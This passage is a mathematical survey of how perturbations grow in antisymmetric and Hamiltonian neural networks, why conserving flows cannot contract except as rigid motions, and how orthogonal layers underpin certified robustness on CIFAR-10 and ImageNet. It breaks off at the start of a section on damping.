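*Generative System Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Casoni, Guidi and colleagues, 2025) restates the textbook theorem that a linear system with constant coefficients and no eigenvalue in the right half-plane has bounded solutions only if every imaginary eigenvalue has as many independent eigenvectors as its multiplicity. Otherwise some solutions grow as powers of t. In an antisymmetric network with constant slopes, this growth is at most linear, because the perturbations of saturated neurons stay constant and act on the other neurons as a constant force.

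### Growth when the slopes change

With fixed slopes, a perturbation that grows during one quarter turn of the ellipse shrinks again during the next. Changing the slopes at the right moment prevents this shrinking. Suppose the slopes are (1, 0.1) for a quarter turn and then (0.1, 1) for the next. The switch changes the direction of the ellipse's long axis, so the perturbation (−3.16, 0), which was about to shrink, grows to (0, −10). The eigenvalues are ±0.316i throughout, yet one cycle, which takes 9.93 time units, multiplies the perturbation by 10, and five cycles multiply it by 100,000.

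This requires only a time-varying bias. Setting b to the desired activation inputs minus Ax gives the inputs Ax + b any values at any time, in any state. The table shows a network that starts at the origin. Changing the sign of an activation input leaves the slope of tanh unchanged but reverses the motion, so the state can return to where it started.

| Quarter turn | Activation inputs | Slopes | Motion of the state | Perturbation at the end |
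|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1.818) | (1, 0.1) | up by 4.71 | (−3.16, 0) |
| 2 | (1.818, 0) | (0.1, 1) | right by 4.71 | (0, −10) |
| 3 | (0, −1.818) | (1, 0.1) | down by 4.71 | (31.6, 0) |
| 4 | (−1.818, 0) | (0.1, 1) | left by 4.71 | (0, 100) |

The state travels around a square and returns to the origin after 19.9 time units. No component of the bias exceeds 6.6 in absolute value. Each lap magnifies a small error in the second variable a hundredfold, even though a plot of this trajectory would look stable. An error in the first variable shrinks by the same factor, since the flow preserves area.

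Trained networks ordinarily have biases that differ from layer to layer. In the recurrent version, the input sequence enters the equation where the bias does, so it can have the same effect, whether by chance or by an attacker's design. The growth rate is ln 10 / 9.93, or 0.232, so γ would have to exceed 0.232 for a leak −γx to stop the growth. The logarithmic norm is 0.45 throughout and bounds the growth per cycle by a factor of 87, which is valid but far above the true factor of 10.

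Even negative eigenvalues do not rule out growth if the matrix changes over time. *Instability in linear cooperative systems of ordinary differential equations* (Mierczyński, 2014) gives the example of a system that alternates every time unit between the matrices (−1, c; 1/(4c), −1) and (−1, 1/(4c); c, −1). Both have eigenvalues −0.5 and −1.5, so every solution would decay to zero if either matrix were kept fixed. But for c = 10, alternating multiplies some solutions by about 15 every two time units.

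Mierczyński proves that solutions still grow when he replaces the jumps with short continuous transitions during which the larger eigenvalue stays at −0.5. He also describes an earlier construction by Josić and Rosenbaum, who rotate a single matrix with negative eigenvalues at a speed that keeps one solution in directions where the matrix stretches vectors.

Conversely, an equation that is unstable when its coefficients are frozen in time can be stable when they vary. In *Stability of Solutions to Damped Equations with Negative Stiffness*, Dix and Terrero-Escalante (2007) find conditions under which this happens for a damped spring that pushes away from its rest position instead of pulling back. They also disprove the belief that it cannot happen when the eigenvalues change slowly.

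### Does slow change rescue the criterion?

In all these examples of growth, the matrix changes quickly. Haber and Ruthotto asked for slow change, and their training penalty covers the biases as well as the weights. Mierczyński cites theorems showing that the eigenvalues do determine stability if the matrix changes slowly enough. But those theorems require the real parts of the eigenvalues to stay below some negative number, so that the decay outweighs any effect of the change. The eigenvalue criterion is designed to reduce that margin to zero.

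Without a margin, even a small and gentle change can cause exponential growth if its timing is right. Keep the first slope at 1 and let the second, s(t), vary slightly. Eliminating δ₂ from the equations for the perturbation gives

δ₁″ = −s(t) δ₁

This is the equation of a swing whose stiffness varies. Suppose s oscillates by 10% around 0.8, at twice the swing's own frequency of 0.894. For small variations, the standard theory of parametric resonance gives a growth rate of one quarter of the relative variation times the swing's frequency, here 0.1 × 0.894 / 4, or 0.022. The perturbation grows tenfold in about 103 time units. Halving the variation halves both the Jacobian's rate of change and the growth rate, but any nonzero variation still produces growth.

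The slopes also depend on the state, so they can change even if the weights and biases are constant. Galimberti and colleagues designed the tanh network with closed orbits, mentioned earlier, as a counterexample to the conjecture of Chang, Chen and colleagues that constant weights and a slowly varying state prevent exploding gradients:

x₁′ = −ε tanh x₂

x₂′ = ε tanh x₁

Haber and Ruthotto's demonstration with the matrix K₀ is based on this equation with ε = 1, apart from the direction of rotation. They described the rotation as preserving distances between features. Their ten layers with h = 0.1 cover only about a sixth of a full turn, too little for the distortion to be noticeable.

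The network conserves the energy H = log cosh x₁ + log cosh x₂. Galimberti and colleagues first show that the state always turns in the same direction, because its angular velocity, ε(x₁ tanh x₁ + x₂ tanh x₂)/‖x‖², is positive. H increases with distance along any ray from the origin, so after a full turn the state must be back at the same distance, and the orbit is closed. Finally, tanh(r)/r falls as r grows, so states farther out turn more slowly and the period increases with the energy.

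For large orbits, it is easy to calculate how quickly neighbouring states get out of phase. Far from the axes both tanh values are close to ±1, so the orbit is nearly a square, with slightly rounded corners on the axes at a distance R from the origin. Each side takes the state a time R/ε, and a lap takes 4R/ε. Moving the state outward by a small distance d, at right angles to its side of the square, increases R by √2 d and makes the lap take 4√2 d/ε longer. Since the displaced state moves at a speed of √2 ε, it falls another 8d behind the original in every lap, whatever the size of the orbit. For R = 5 and ε = 1, ten laps take 200 time units and stretch the perturbation about 80-fold.

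The growth is linear, not exponential as in the switching example. A small displacement along the orbit is a delay, which is unchanged after one lap. An outward displacement changes the energy, and this change stays constant, so the displacement is still there after a lap, along with some additional delay. Each lap adds the same delay, as in a shear. In two dimensions there is no other direction in which the perturbation could grow.

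In a simulation with ε = 1 and an initial offset of 0.005, Galimberti and colleagues found that the distance between the trajectories, divided by the offset, rises until it levels off, when the two states are about as far apart as the orbit allows. Their derivation equates the norm of the sensitivity matrix with the orbit's diameter divided by an offset that tends to zero, which would make the norm infinite. For any finite T the norm is finite, because trajectories that start closer together take proportionally longer to separate by the full diameter. But the norm grows without bound as T increases, which refutes the conjecture.

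They also stress that the example works however small ε is, but ε slows the rotation and the change of the Jacobian equally, and measuring time in units of 1/ε removes it from the equation. Small orbits are a better test of slow change. On an orbit of radius r much smaller than 1, the slopes stay between 1 − r² and 1, so the Jacobian is almost constant. Outward perturbations still grow slowly and without bound, by a factor of roughly εr²t/2 once t is large.

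### More variables and chaos

With constant weights and two variables, conservation of energy confines the state to a curve. With four variables the energy surface has three dimensions, which leaves room for exponential growth. The second-order network y″ = −Kᵀ tanh(Ky) provides an example. Let K be (1, 2; 1, −2), so that the equations are

y₁″ = −tanh(y₁ + 2y₂) − tanh(y₁ − 2y₂)

y₂″ = −2 tanh(y₁ + 2y₂) + 2 tanh(y₁ − 2y₂)

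The weights are constant, there is no bias, the energy is conserved and bounds the state, and the eigenvalues of the Jacobian are imaginary everywhere. If y₂ and its velocity start at zero, they remain zero, and y₁ swings back and forth. A small disturbance u of y₂ obeys

u″ = −8u / cosh²(y₁)

At high energy, y₁ is far from zero nearly all the time. While it is, the force on u vanishes and u drifts at a constant velocity. Each time y₁ passes through zero at speed v, a brief kick changes u's velocity by −16u/v. The next kick comes about v time units later.

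One drift followed by one kick multiplies the pair (u, u′) by the matrix (1, v; −16/v, −15). Its eigenvalues are −13.9 and −0.07 for every v. The kick pushes u back toward zero so hard that it overshoots, and by the next kick u is about 14 times as large, with the opposite sign. The disturbance therefore grows exponentially while it remains small.

The two eigenvalues are reciprocals, like the factors 10 and 0.1 in the switching example. This follows from the symplectic condition MᵀQM = Q. When Q is invertible, the condition gives M⁻¹ = Q⁻¹MᵀQ, so M⁻¹ has the same eigenvalues as M, and every eigenvalue λ has a partner 1/λ.

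Lyapunov exponents are the long-term average exponential rates at which perturbations in different directions grow or shrink along a trajectory. A bounded system with a positive exponent is usually called chaotic. In a Hamiltonian flow, the exponents come in pairs, +χ and −χ. When the weights are constant, one pair is zero because energy is conserved and a perturbation along the trajectory only shifts its timing. A system with two variables has only this pair, but one with four variables has a second pair that need not be zero.

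Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, show how to compute all the Lyapunov exponents of a network. They multiply a set of perpendicular perturbations by the Jacobian of each step along a trajectory. Every few steps, before the perturbations all line up with the fastest-growing direction, they make the set perpendicular again and record how much each perturbation has grown. Each exponent is the logarithm of one perturbation's growth, averaged over time.

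The networks that Engelken and colleagues study have random weights and a leak, so they do not conserve energy. Large ones become chaotic once the coupling strength exceeds a critical value. Their Lyapunov exponents are then symmetric around −1/τ, where τ is the leak's time constant, and Engelken and colleagues compare this symmetry to that of chaotic Hamiltonian systems. The leak shifts the centre of the spectrum below zero, but the largest exponent is still positive under strong coupling.

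Galimberti and colleagues prove only one general upper bound on this growth for Hamiltonian networks, and it increases exponentially with depth. The bound is √n exp(QT), where Q is √n times the largest activation slope times the maximum of ‖K‖²‖Ω‖ over the layers. This is looser than necessary, because the logarithmic norm of ΩKᵀDK is at most half the largest slope times ‖K‖²‖Ω‖. A bound based on the logarithmic norm therefore drops both factors of √n and halves the remaining exponent. For one lap of the R = 5 orbit with ε = 1, the √n exp(QT) bound is about 3 × 10¹², the logarithmic norm gives 22,000, and the actual growth factor is about 8. Galimberti and colleagues recommend penalising the norms of the weights to limit the growth.

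Growth in practice can be far more moderate. In the conference version, Galimberti and colleagues tracked the norm of the sensitivity matrix while training 64-layer networks on "double moons", a set of points on two interlocking crescents. The norm stayed between 1 and 17 when the weights could differ between layers, and between 1 and 37 when all layers shared the same weights. These are good results for training, but they don't guarantee robustness because they were measured only along particular trajectories. Even a proved bound of 37 would give a certified radius 37 times smaller than that of a flow that never stretches distances.

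### Bounded states and bounded differences

Conservation of energy can limit the distance between two trajectories, but a small perturbation can still grow within that limit. A trajectory that starts in the set of states with energy at most E never leaves it. If the set is bounded, an original and a perturbed trajectory that both start in it can never be farther apart than its diameter.

That limit does not shrink with the perturbation. The orbit with R = 5 has a diameter of about 8.6, so if a perturbation does not raise the energy, the energy bound guarantees only that the final states are at most 8.6 apart, whether the initial distance was 1 or 0.005. A Lipschitz constant would have to be at least 1,720 to allow for that separation from an initial distance of 0.005, and no finite constant allows for all smaller perturbations at every depth. The energy bound could certify a prediction only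 if the classifier assigned every state in the set to the same class, and so did not distinguish between those inputs.

Casoni and colleagues apply Lyapunov's stability theorem to tanh networks with antisymmetric weights. The energy is zero at the origin, positive everywhere else and never increases, so states that start near the origin stay near it. This result compares each trajectory with the solution that stays at the origin, not with neighbouring trajectories. Casoni and colleagues also describe the closed orbits as stable limit cycles. A limit cycle in the usual sense attracts the trajectories around it, but here every energy has its own orbit, and a perturbed state remains on the new one. The states moving along these orbits do not stay close to each other, even though the orbits do as curves.

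Even the bound on individual states depends on the activation function. Casoni and colleagues simulated two-variable antisymmetric networks and found that the states diverged with ReLU. When A is the rotation matrix and both variables are positive, x₁ stays constant and x₂ grows at the rate x₁. The energy in this region is ½x₁², so it stays constant while the state goes to infinity.

### Where eigenvalues remain reliable

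The original argument is correct for a linear system whose constant Jacobian has only imaginary eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors, because no perturbation ever grows by more than a factor of the condition number of the eigenvector matrix P. If the Jacobian is also antisymmetric, P can be chosen with condition number 1, and every perturbation keeps its length. But a network whose Jacobian is the same for every state is linear apart from its biases, and stacking such layers produces only another linear map plus a constant.

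For a more accurate statement about time-varying systems, Haber and Ruthotto, as well as Chang, Chen and colleagues, refer readers to kinematic eigenvalues. These come from a change of variables δ = R(t)z, where R(t) and its inverse stay bounded and the equation for z is diagonal, so each component of z grows or shrinks independently at its own rate. These rates are the kinematic eigenvalues, and their real parts, integrated over time, determine whether perturbations grow. In the switching example, the frozen eigenvalues are ±0.316i, while the kinematic eigenvalues can be chosen with constant real parts of ±0.232, which correspond to the tenfold growth and the tenfold shrinkage per cycle.

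R(t) is hard to find. As Galimberti and colleagues point out, it depends on the sensitivity matrix itself, so computing the kinematic eigenvalues is as hard as solving the equation they are supposed to replace. These eigenvalues also describe only a single trajectory, whereas a certificate has to cover every trajectory that starts within the certified radius.

The logarithmic norm avoids this difficulty because it needs only the Jacobian, not the solution. *Stability criterion for linear systems of ordinary differential equations* (2021) gives a test based on it: a time-varying linear system is stable if the integral of its logarithmic norm stays below a fixed bound at all times. In the switching example, the integral increases by 4.47 in every cycle, so the system correctly fails the test.

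## Why a conserving flow cannot contract, and the exception of rotations

The examples so far prove that a conserving network can magnify perturbations, but not that every such network does. No choice of weights can make all perturbations shrink, and the only conserving flows that never stretch any distance are rigid motions.

### A lower bound on the sensitivity matrix

Take the general Hamiltonian network x′ = ΩKᵀσ(Kx + b), whose Jacobian is J = ΩB with the symmetric matrix B = KᵀDK. Suppose that Ω is the same at all times, while K and b may change freely. Starting the clock earlier by a short time ds multiplies the sensitivity matrix Φ(T, s) on the right by I + J ds, so its derivative in s is −ΦJ. Therefore

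d/ds (ΦΩΦᵀ) = −Φ(JΩ + ΩJᵀ)Φᵀ = −Φ(ΩBΩ − ΩBΩ)Φᵀ = 0

At s = T the matrix Φ is the identity, so ΦΩΦᵀ = Ω for every s. Therefore Φᵀ, which carries gradients backward, is symplectic with respect to Ω. Galimberti and colleagues present this result as a version of Poincaré's theorem on Hamiltonian flows that lets the weights change.

The lower bound takes one more line. The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, and Φ and Φᵀ have the same Euclidean norm, so ‖Ω‖ ≤ ‖Φ‖²‖Ω‖. If Ω is not zero, dividing by ‖Ω‖ gives

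‖Φ(T, s)‖ ≥ 1

for any depth and any weights. Galimberti and colleagues state this for every submultiplicative norm, although some of these norms give Φ and Φᵀ different values. For invertible Ω the statement is still correct, because the eigenvalues of Φ come in pairs λ and 1/λ, and no such norm can be smaller than the absolute value of an eigenvalue.

The same bound holds for the semi-implicit Euler layers, and Galimberti and colleagues checked it while training a 32-layer network on the double moons. Over 960 training steps, the norm stayed between 1 and 11. An ordinary feed-forward network with 32 tanh layers classified only half of the test points correctly, no better than guessing. After 400 steps, its sensitivity matrices were close to zero for all but the last few layers.

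### Singular values in pairs

The bound is on the norm of Φ, which is its largest singular value. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions, and a particular gradient may point in the direction with the smallest factor.

When Ω has the standard block form (0, I; −I, 0), the smallest singular value of Φ is exactly 1/‖Φ‖. Solving ΦΩΦᵀ = Ω for the inverse gives Φ⁻¹ = ΩΦᵀΩ⁻¹. Since this Ω is orthogonal, multiplying by Ω or Ω⁻¹ leaves singular values unchanged, so Φ⁻¹ has the same singular values as Φ. The singular values of Φ⁻¹ are also the reciprocals of those of Φ, so whenever s is a singular value of Φ, 1/s is one too. The smallest is therefore the reciprocal of the largest, which is ‖Φ‖.

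A gradient in the least favourable direction therefore shrinks by the same factor as the worst perturbation grows. When the norm in the double-moons experiment is 11, a gradient in that direction keeps only 9% of its length. The theorem rules out all gradients vanishing at once, but an individual gradient can still vanish if perturbations in some other direction explode.

### Volume rules out contraction

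The symplectic argument requires a constant Ω, but volume preservation needs only a Jacobian with zero trace. During a short time dt, Φ gains a factor I + J dt, whose determinant is 1 + tr(J) dt up to terms of order dt². This gives

d/dt det Φ = tr(J) det Φ

A matrix and its transpose have the same trace. The transpose of J = ΩB is −BΩ, and BΩ has the same trace as ΩB, so the trace of J equals its own negative and must be zero. A zero trace keeps the determinant of Φ constant, and since Φ starts as the identity, that determinant is always 1.

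The absolute value of the determinant is the product of all the singular values. If that product is 1, the singular values cannot all be below 1, so ‖Φ‖ ≥ 1 again, even if Ω is not constant. The argument also covers the layers, since each half of a semi-implicit Euler step has determinant 1. A forward Euler step has determinant det(I + hJ), the product of the factors 1 + h²ω² for each pair of eigenvalues ±iω, so it cannot decrease volume.

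Contraction in the Euclidean norm is therefore impossible, but a system may fail to contract in one norm and still contract in another. The most general way to measure a perturbation δ in this setting is by √(δᵀPδ), where P is a positive definite matrix that may depend on the state and the time. Suppose the eigenvalues of P always lie between two positive constants m and M, and that every perturbation, measured this way, shrinks at least as fast as exp(−ρt). Translated back into ordinary lengths, every singular value of Φ(t, 0) is at most C exp(−ρt), with C = √(M/m). The determinant then satisfies

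1 = det Φ ≤ (C exp(−ρt))ⁿ

For C = 10 and ρ = 0.5, this fails once t exceeds 4.6. A network that stops earlier does not contradict the inequality, but the factor C exp(−ρT) is then still at least 1, so the claimed contraction never gives the flow a Lipschitz constant below 1.

The bounds on P are essential, because without them even a rotation can count as contracting. With P = exp(−2ρt) I, the length of a perturbation measured in the metric P shrinks over time, while its Euclidean length stays the same.

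### Non-squeezing

Volume preservation alone does not prevent a flow from contracting the part of the state that a read-out uses. For example, if a four-dimensional state consists of the pairs (p₁, q₁) and (p₂, q₂), a map that shrinks the first pair tenfold and stretches the second tenfold preserves volume. If the read-out uses only p₁ and q₁, the map reduces every perturbation in its input to a tenth of its original size.

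Mikhail Gromov proved in 1985 that no symplectic map can fit a ball of radius r into a cylinder whose cross-section is a disc of radius less than r in the (p₁, q₁) plane. By this result, known as the non-squeezing theorem, if the perturbed starting states of a Hamiltonian network in standard form fill a ball of radius r, their final values of p₁ and q₁ cannot all lie in a smaller disc, whatever the weights.

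Gromov's proof is hard, but the version for very small balls follows from ΦΩΦᵀ = Ω. Let a and b be the rows of Φ that produce p₁ and q₁, so that aᵀΩb = 1. The vector Ωb has the same length as b and is perpendicular to it, so only the part of a perpendicular to b contributes to aᵀΩb. The length of that part times the length of b is therefore at least 1. This is the area of the parallelogram spanned by a and b, which is also the factor by which Φ multiplies the area of the ball's shadow on the (p₁, q₁) plane. The shadow's area is therefore at least πr².

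The theorem applies only to matching pairs, such as q₁ and p₁. The map that divides both p₁ and p₂ by ten and multiplies both q₁ and q₂ by ten is symplectic, so every perturbation may shrink in a read-out of p₁ and p₂.

### When input and read-out use only half of the state

In practice, a ball of perturbed inputs forms a thin sheet with zero volume in the state space, because only some of the state variables start with data. Haber and Ruthotto's paired network starts with z = 0, and Galimberti and colleagues append two zeros to each two-dimensional data point. In a distributed version of their network, only two of the 16 state variables start with data. Conserving volume therefore places no direct limit on how the flow changes the sheet. If the read-out also uses only half of the state, the limits on the whole matrix Φ do not carry over to the block that links the input to the scores.

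A rotation shows the effect most simply. With y′ = −z, z′ = y and z(0) = 0, the first half ends at

y(T) = y(0) cos T

so a classifier that reads only y sees every difference between inputs multiplied by |cos T|. At T = 1 this factor is 0.54, and at T = π/2 it is zero. The differences themselves survive in z(T) = y(0) sin T, which the classifier ignores.

A classifier built on a conserving flow can therefore shrink distances, but using this to get larger certificates has several weaknesses. The rotation shrinks the differences between classes by the same factor, so the read-out weights have to grow by 1/cos T to produce the same scores, and the certified radius doesn't change. How much a feature shrinks also depends on T and the feature's frequency. At T = π/2, a feature that rotates at frequency 1 has vanished from y, but a feature at frequency 2 is back at full size with its sign reversed.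 Finally, a certificate would need a bound on the relevant block of Φ for all starting states. The logarithmic norm bounds the whole matrix, so it cannot give a bound below 1 for that block.

Starting at rest does not prevent growth either. In the chaotic second-order network described earlier, a small displacement of y₂ with zero initial velocity grows 15-fold by the second crossing of y₁ = 0 and about 209-fold by the third, and all of this growth appears in a read-out of positions alone. The protection against vanishing gradients also disappears, because the gradient that reaches the encoder of the rotating network shrinks by the same factor of cos T.

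There is one case in which the half-state view leads to a guarantee. Take the second-order network y″ = −Kᵀσ(Ky + b), start it at rest, and advance it by a single leapfrog step of length h. The new position is

y₁ = y₀ − (h²/2) Kᵀσ(Ky₀ + b)

The derivative of this map is I − (h²/2)KᵀDK. If the activation slopes lie between 0 and 1, its eigenvalues lie between 1 − h²‖K‖²/2 and 1, so no perturbation of the position grows as long as h ≤ 2/‖K‖. At h = 2/‖K‖ the map is the convex potential layer, which Meunier and colleagues introduced in 2022 and which Brau and colleagues list among the layers with a proved Lipschitz constant of 1. But stacking such layers means resetting the velocity to zero before each one. This removes the kinetic energy, so the stack is damped and does not conserve energy.

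### A Lipschitz constant of 1 leaves only rigid motions

A conserving flow cannot have a Lipschitz constant below 1 on the full state. A constant of exactly 1 would still be useful, because the flow would then not weaken the certificate at any depth. The following argument shows which conserving flows achieve it.

Suppose a smooth, volume-preserving flow from time 0 to T never stretches a distance. Then no singular value of Φ(T, 0) exceeds 1, whatever the starting state. Their product is 1, so none of them can be below 1 either. All of them equal 1, and Φ is an orthogonal matrix everywhere. The derivative of the inverse flow is then orthogonal everywhere too. Integrating along straight lines shows that neither the flow nor its inverse stretches any distance, so the flow preserves every distance exactly. A map of Euclidean space with this property also preserves angles, and it must have the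 form

x(T) = R x(0) + c

with a constant orthogonal matrix R. Since det R = 1, this is a rotation followed by a shift, in other words a rigid motion.

A nonlinear conserving flow therefore stretches at least one perturbation, unless its nonlinear parts cancel out by time T. In that case, a single linear layer could replace the whole flow.

The logarithmic norm leads to the same conclusion at each instant. The symmetric part of J has zero trace, so its largest eigenvalue is positive unless the symmetric part is zero. In the antisymmetric network x′ = σ(Ax + b), the entries of the symmetric part are

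aᵢⱼ(dᵢ − dⱼ)/2

where aᵢⱼ is an entry of A and dᵢ and dⱼ are the activation slopes of the two neurons. The logarithmic norm is zero only when every two neurons joined by a nonzero weight have the same slope. As soon as one of them saturates more than the other, some perturbation begins to grow.

The theorem does not determine how large the stretching must be, and a Lipschitz constant of 1.01 would be nearly as good for a certificate as 1. But in the standard form, the singular values come in reciprocal pairs, so a limit on stretching is also an equal limit on shrinking. If the flow has Lipschitz constant L, its inverse has the same constant, and the flow multiplies every distance by a factor between 1/L and L. With L = 1.1, no two states end up more than 10% farther apart or about 9% closer together. Such a flow is close to rigid and can do little to rearrange the data before the read-out.

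### Rotations as layers

Since rotations are the one safe kind of conserving flow, a designer can use them as linear layers and put the nonlinearity elsewhere. The equation x′ = Ax with a constant antisymmetric A has the solution x(1) = exp(A) x(0), where

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

The transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal and preserves every length. Training can again use A = K − Kᵀ. The Cayley transform (I − A)⁻¹(I + A) is an alternative that is also exactly orthogonal. It gives the same result as solving x′ = 2Ax over one unit of time with a single step of the implicit midpoint rule, a numerical method that preserves the length of the state.

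For images, the linear map should be a convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, worked out how to make the matrix of a convolution antisymmetric. Transposing that matrix amounts to flipping the filter horizontally and vertically and exchanging its input and output channels. Subtracting the flipped filter from the original therefore gives an antisymmetric convolution, and every antisymmetric convolution with a filter of odd height and width arises this way. With one channel, a 3 × 3 filter of this kind has the form

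(a, b, c; d, 0, −d; −c, −b, −a)

If d is the only nonzero entry, the filter takes the difference between each pixel's left and right neighbours. Its exponential roughly shifts the image sideways.

The layer never computes the matrix exponential itself. It applies the filter repeatedly to the image and adds up the results with the weights 1, 1, 1/2, 1/6 and so on. Because the eigenvalues of J (here the matrix of the convolution) are imaginary, stopping after k terms causes an error of at most

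‖J‖ᵏ / k!

Singla and Feizi normalise the filter to keep ‖J‖ at or below 1.8 and report an error bound of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ for 12 terms. A thousand such layers could therefore stretch a perturbation by at most 0.24%. Keeping only two terms gives I + J, a forward Euler step, which stretches some perturbations by a factor of 2.06 when ‖J‖ = 1.8.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, warn that truncating the series may push the Lipschitz constant above 1. With 12 terms and a reliable upper bound on ‖J‖, the excess is negligible. With six terms, the error bound is 0.047 per layer, which would allow a Lipschitz constant of up to 2.5 over twenty layers.

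### Folding instead of flowing

A stack of rotations is another rotation, so the network needs a nonlinear activation between them. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1 and keeps the certificate valid, but sets negative values to zero and blocks their gradients. Singla and Feizi follow Anil and colleagues, who pointed out that a network of layers with Lipschitz constant 1 gradually loses its gradients unless every layer's derivative is orthogonal.

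By the rigid-motion theorem, no smooth conserving flow can be a nonlinear layer with an orthogonal derivative everywhere. A fold is nonlinear and has an orthogonal derivative everywhere except at its kink. The simplest fold is the absolute value, whose slope is −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. It preserves the length of every small perturbation that doesn't cross zero, but it sends 3 and −3 to the same output. The theorem doesn't apply to the absolute value because it has a kink at zero and no inverse.

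The usual activation is MaxMin, which arranges neurons in pairs and puts the larger value of each pair first. It maps both (5, 3) and (3, 5) to (5, 3), so two inputs 2.83 apart get the same output, even though the derivative is orthogonal wherever the two values in a pair differ. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove in *LipNeXt* that MaxMin is an absolute value in rotated coordinates. Rotating each pair by 45° gives its difference and its sum, each divided by √2. MaxMin takes the absolute value of the difference, leaves the sum unchanged, and rotates the pair back.

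Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, show that a continuous piecewise linear function with orthogonal Jacobians can change from one linear piece to the next only by a reflection. Suppose an activation multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix Q₁ on one side of a plane through the origin and by a different orthogonal matrix Q₂ on the other. For the activation to be continuous, Q₁ and Q₂ must agree on the plane. Then Q₁ᵀQ₂ leaves every vector in the plane unchanged, and the only orthogonal matrices that do this are the identity and the reflection in that plane. Because Q₁ and Q₂ differ, Q₁ᵀQ₂ must be the reflection, so their determinants have opposite signs. A flow cannot produce this change of sign, because the determinant of its sensitivity matrix starts at 1 and never reaches zero, so it stays positive.

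Such a network alternates rigid motions, which preserve distances, with folds, which bring some distant inputs together without moving any inputs farther apart. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 at any depth, but it is no longer the flow of a differential equation. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Anil and colleagues that networks with sorting activations of this type can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1. In that proof, distance is the largest change in any coordinate, and Brau and colleagues caution that the result does not transfer directly to Euclidean distance.

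### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The standard measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. The usual radii for CIFAR-10 are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (0.141, 0.282 and 0.424), measured as Euclidean distances between images with pixel values from 0 to 1. In a plot by Brau and colleagues, the margin of an ordinary 56-layer residual network falls from 10.2 at one CIFAR-10 image to zero within a distance of about 0.07, whereas a network with Lipschitz constant 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 at the same image.

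In their network BRONet, Lai and colleagues replace the exponential with the matrix I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which reverses every vector in the space spanned by the columns of V and leaves vectors perpendicular to that space unchanged. This matrix is orthogonal and can be computed without a series.

In LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues store orthogonal matrices directly and use the exponential only to update them. Each training step multiplies a weight matrix by exp(Δ), where Δ is antisymmetric and small because the learning rate is small. When the norm of Δ is below 0.05, they truncate the exponential's power series after Δ²/2, which leaves an error of at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ by Singla and Feizi's bound. They reset each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every training epoch to keep these errors from accumulating.

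LipNeXt also does without convolutions. Hu and colleagues show that a convolution with one channel, a small filter and wrap-around edges preserves all lengths only if it just shifts the image, possibly changing its sign. So their layers shift some channels by one pixel and use orthogonal matrices for the mixing.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10, in percent. The networks in the last three rows also trained on synthetic images from a diffusion model.

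| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 0.141 | Certified at 0.282 | Certified at 0.424 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skew orthogonal, 20 layers | 27 million | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| Skew orthogonal, newer architecture | 83 million | 86.6 | 78.2 | 67.0 | 54.1 |
| Block reflector, newer architecture | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
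| LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The two "newer architecture" rows come from a comparison by Lai and colleagues, who changed the convolutional layers but kept the overall design, loss function and data essentially the same. The antisymmetric exponential from 2021 scored only 0.1 points lower than their own layer at the smallest radius. Its improvement from 62.6% to 78.2% therefore comes mostly from the surrounding architecture, the training loss and the additional images rather than from the orthogonal layer itself.

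The loss matters because a Lipschitz constant of 1 does not by itself produce large margins. Singla and colleagues subtract a multiple of the certified radius from the loss for correctly classified images. Lai and colleagues found that rewarding ever-larger margins on every image wastes the network's limited capacity. Their loss shrinks toward zero for images that already have a comfortable margin, so training can concentrate on the others.

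If the rows of the last layer must be perpendicular, a change made for one class forces changes in all the others, which is a heavy constraint with 100 classes. Singla and colleagues require only that each row wᵢ has length 1. They divide the gap between the scores of classes i and j by ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ and take the smallest result as the certified radius. In a 15-layer network on CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy by 4.80 points and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.141 by 4.71 points.

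On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a LipNeXt model with two billion parameters classified 57.0% of the test images correctly and certified 41.2% at radius 0.141. A separate model trained for radius 1 classified 41.0% correctly and certified 22.4%. On a subset of 400 classes, with the width held fixed, certified accuracy at radius 1 stayed nearly constant as depth increased, at 26.2% with 32 layers, 26.9% with 64 and 26.8% with 128.

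The method does not extend easily to transformers, because ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

They also point out that the proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit number format, so the validity of its constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. The risk is more serious in networks that estimate a layer's norm with the power method, which approaches the true value from below. Stopping it early underestimates the Lipschitz constant and overstates the certified radius. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the published code of one such certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at radius 1.58, even though adversarial examples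 existed within that distance. Methods that approach the norm from above, such as Gram iteration, avoid the underestimate.

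## Adding damping until perturbations shrink

Damping gives the Jacobian a negative trace, so the flow shrinks volume instead of preserving it, as contraction requires. Shrinking volume is not enough for contraction, because perturbations in one direction can still grow. Whether all perturbations shrink depends more on where the damping enters the equation than on how strong it is.

### A leak inside the activation

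The diffusion term that earlier designers used to repair forward Euler sits inside the activation function:

x′ = σ((A − γI)x + b)

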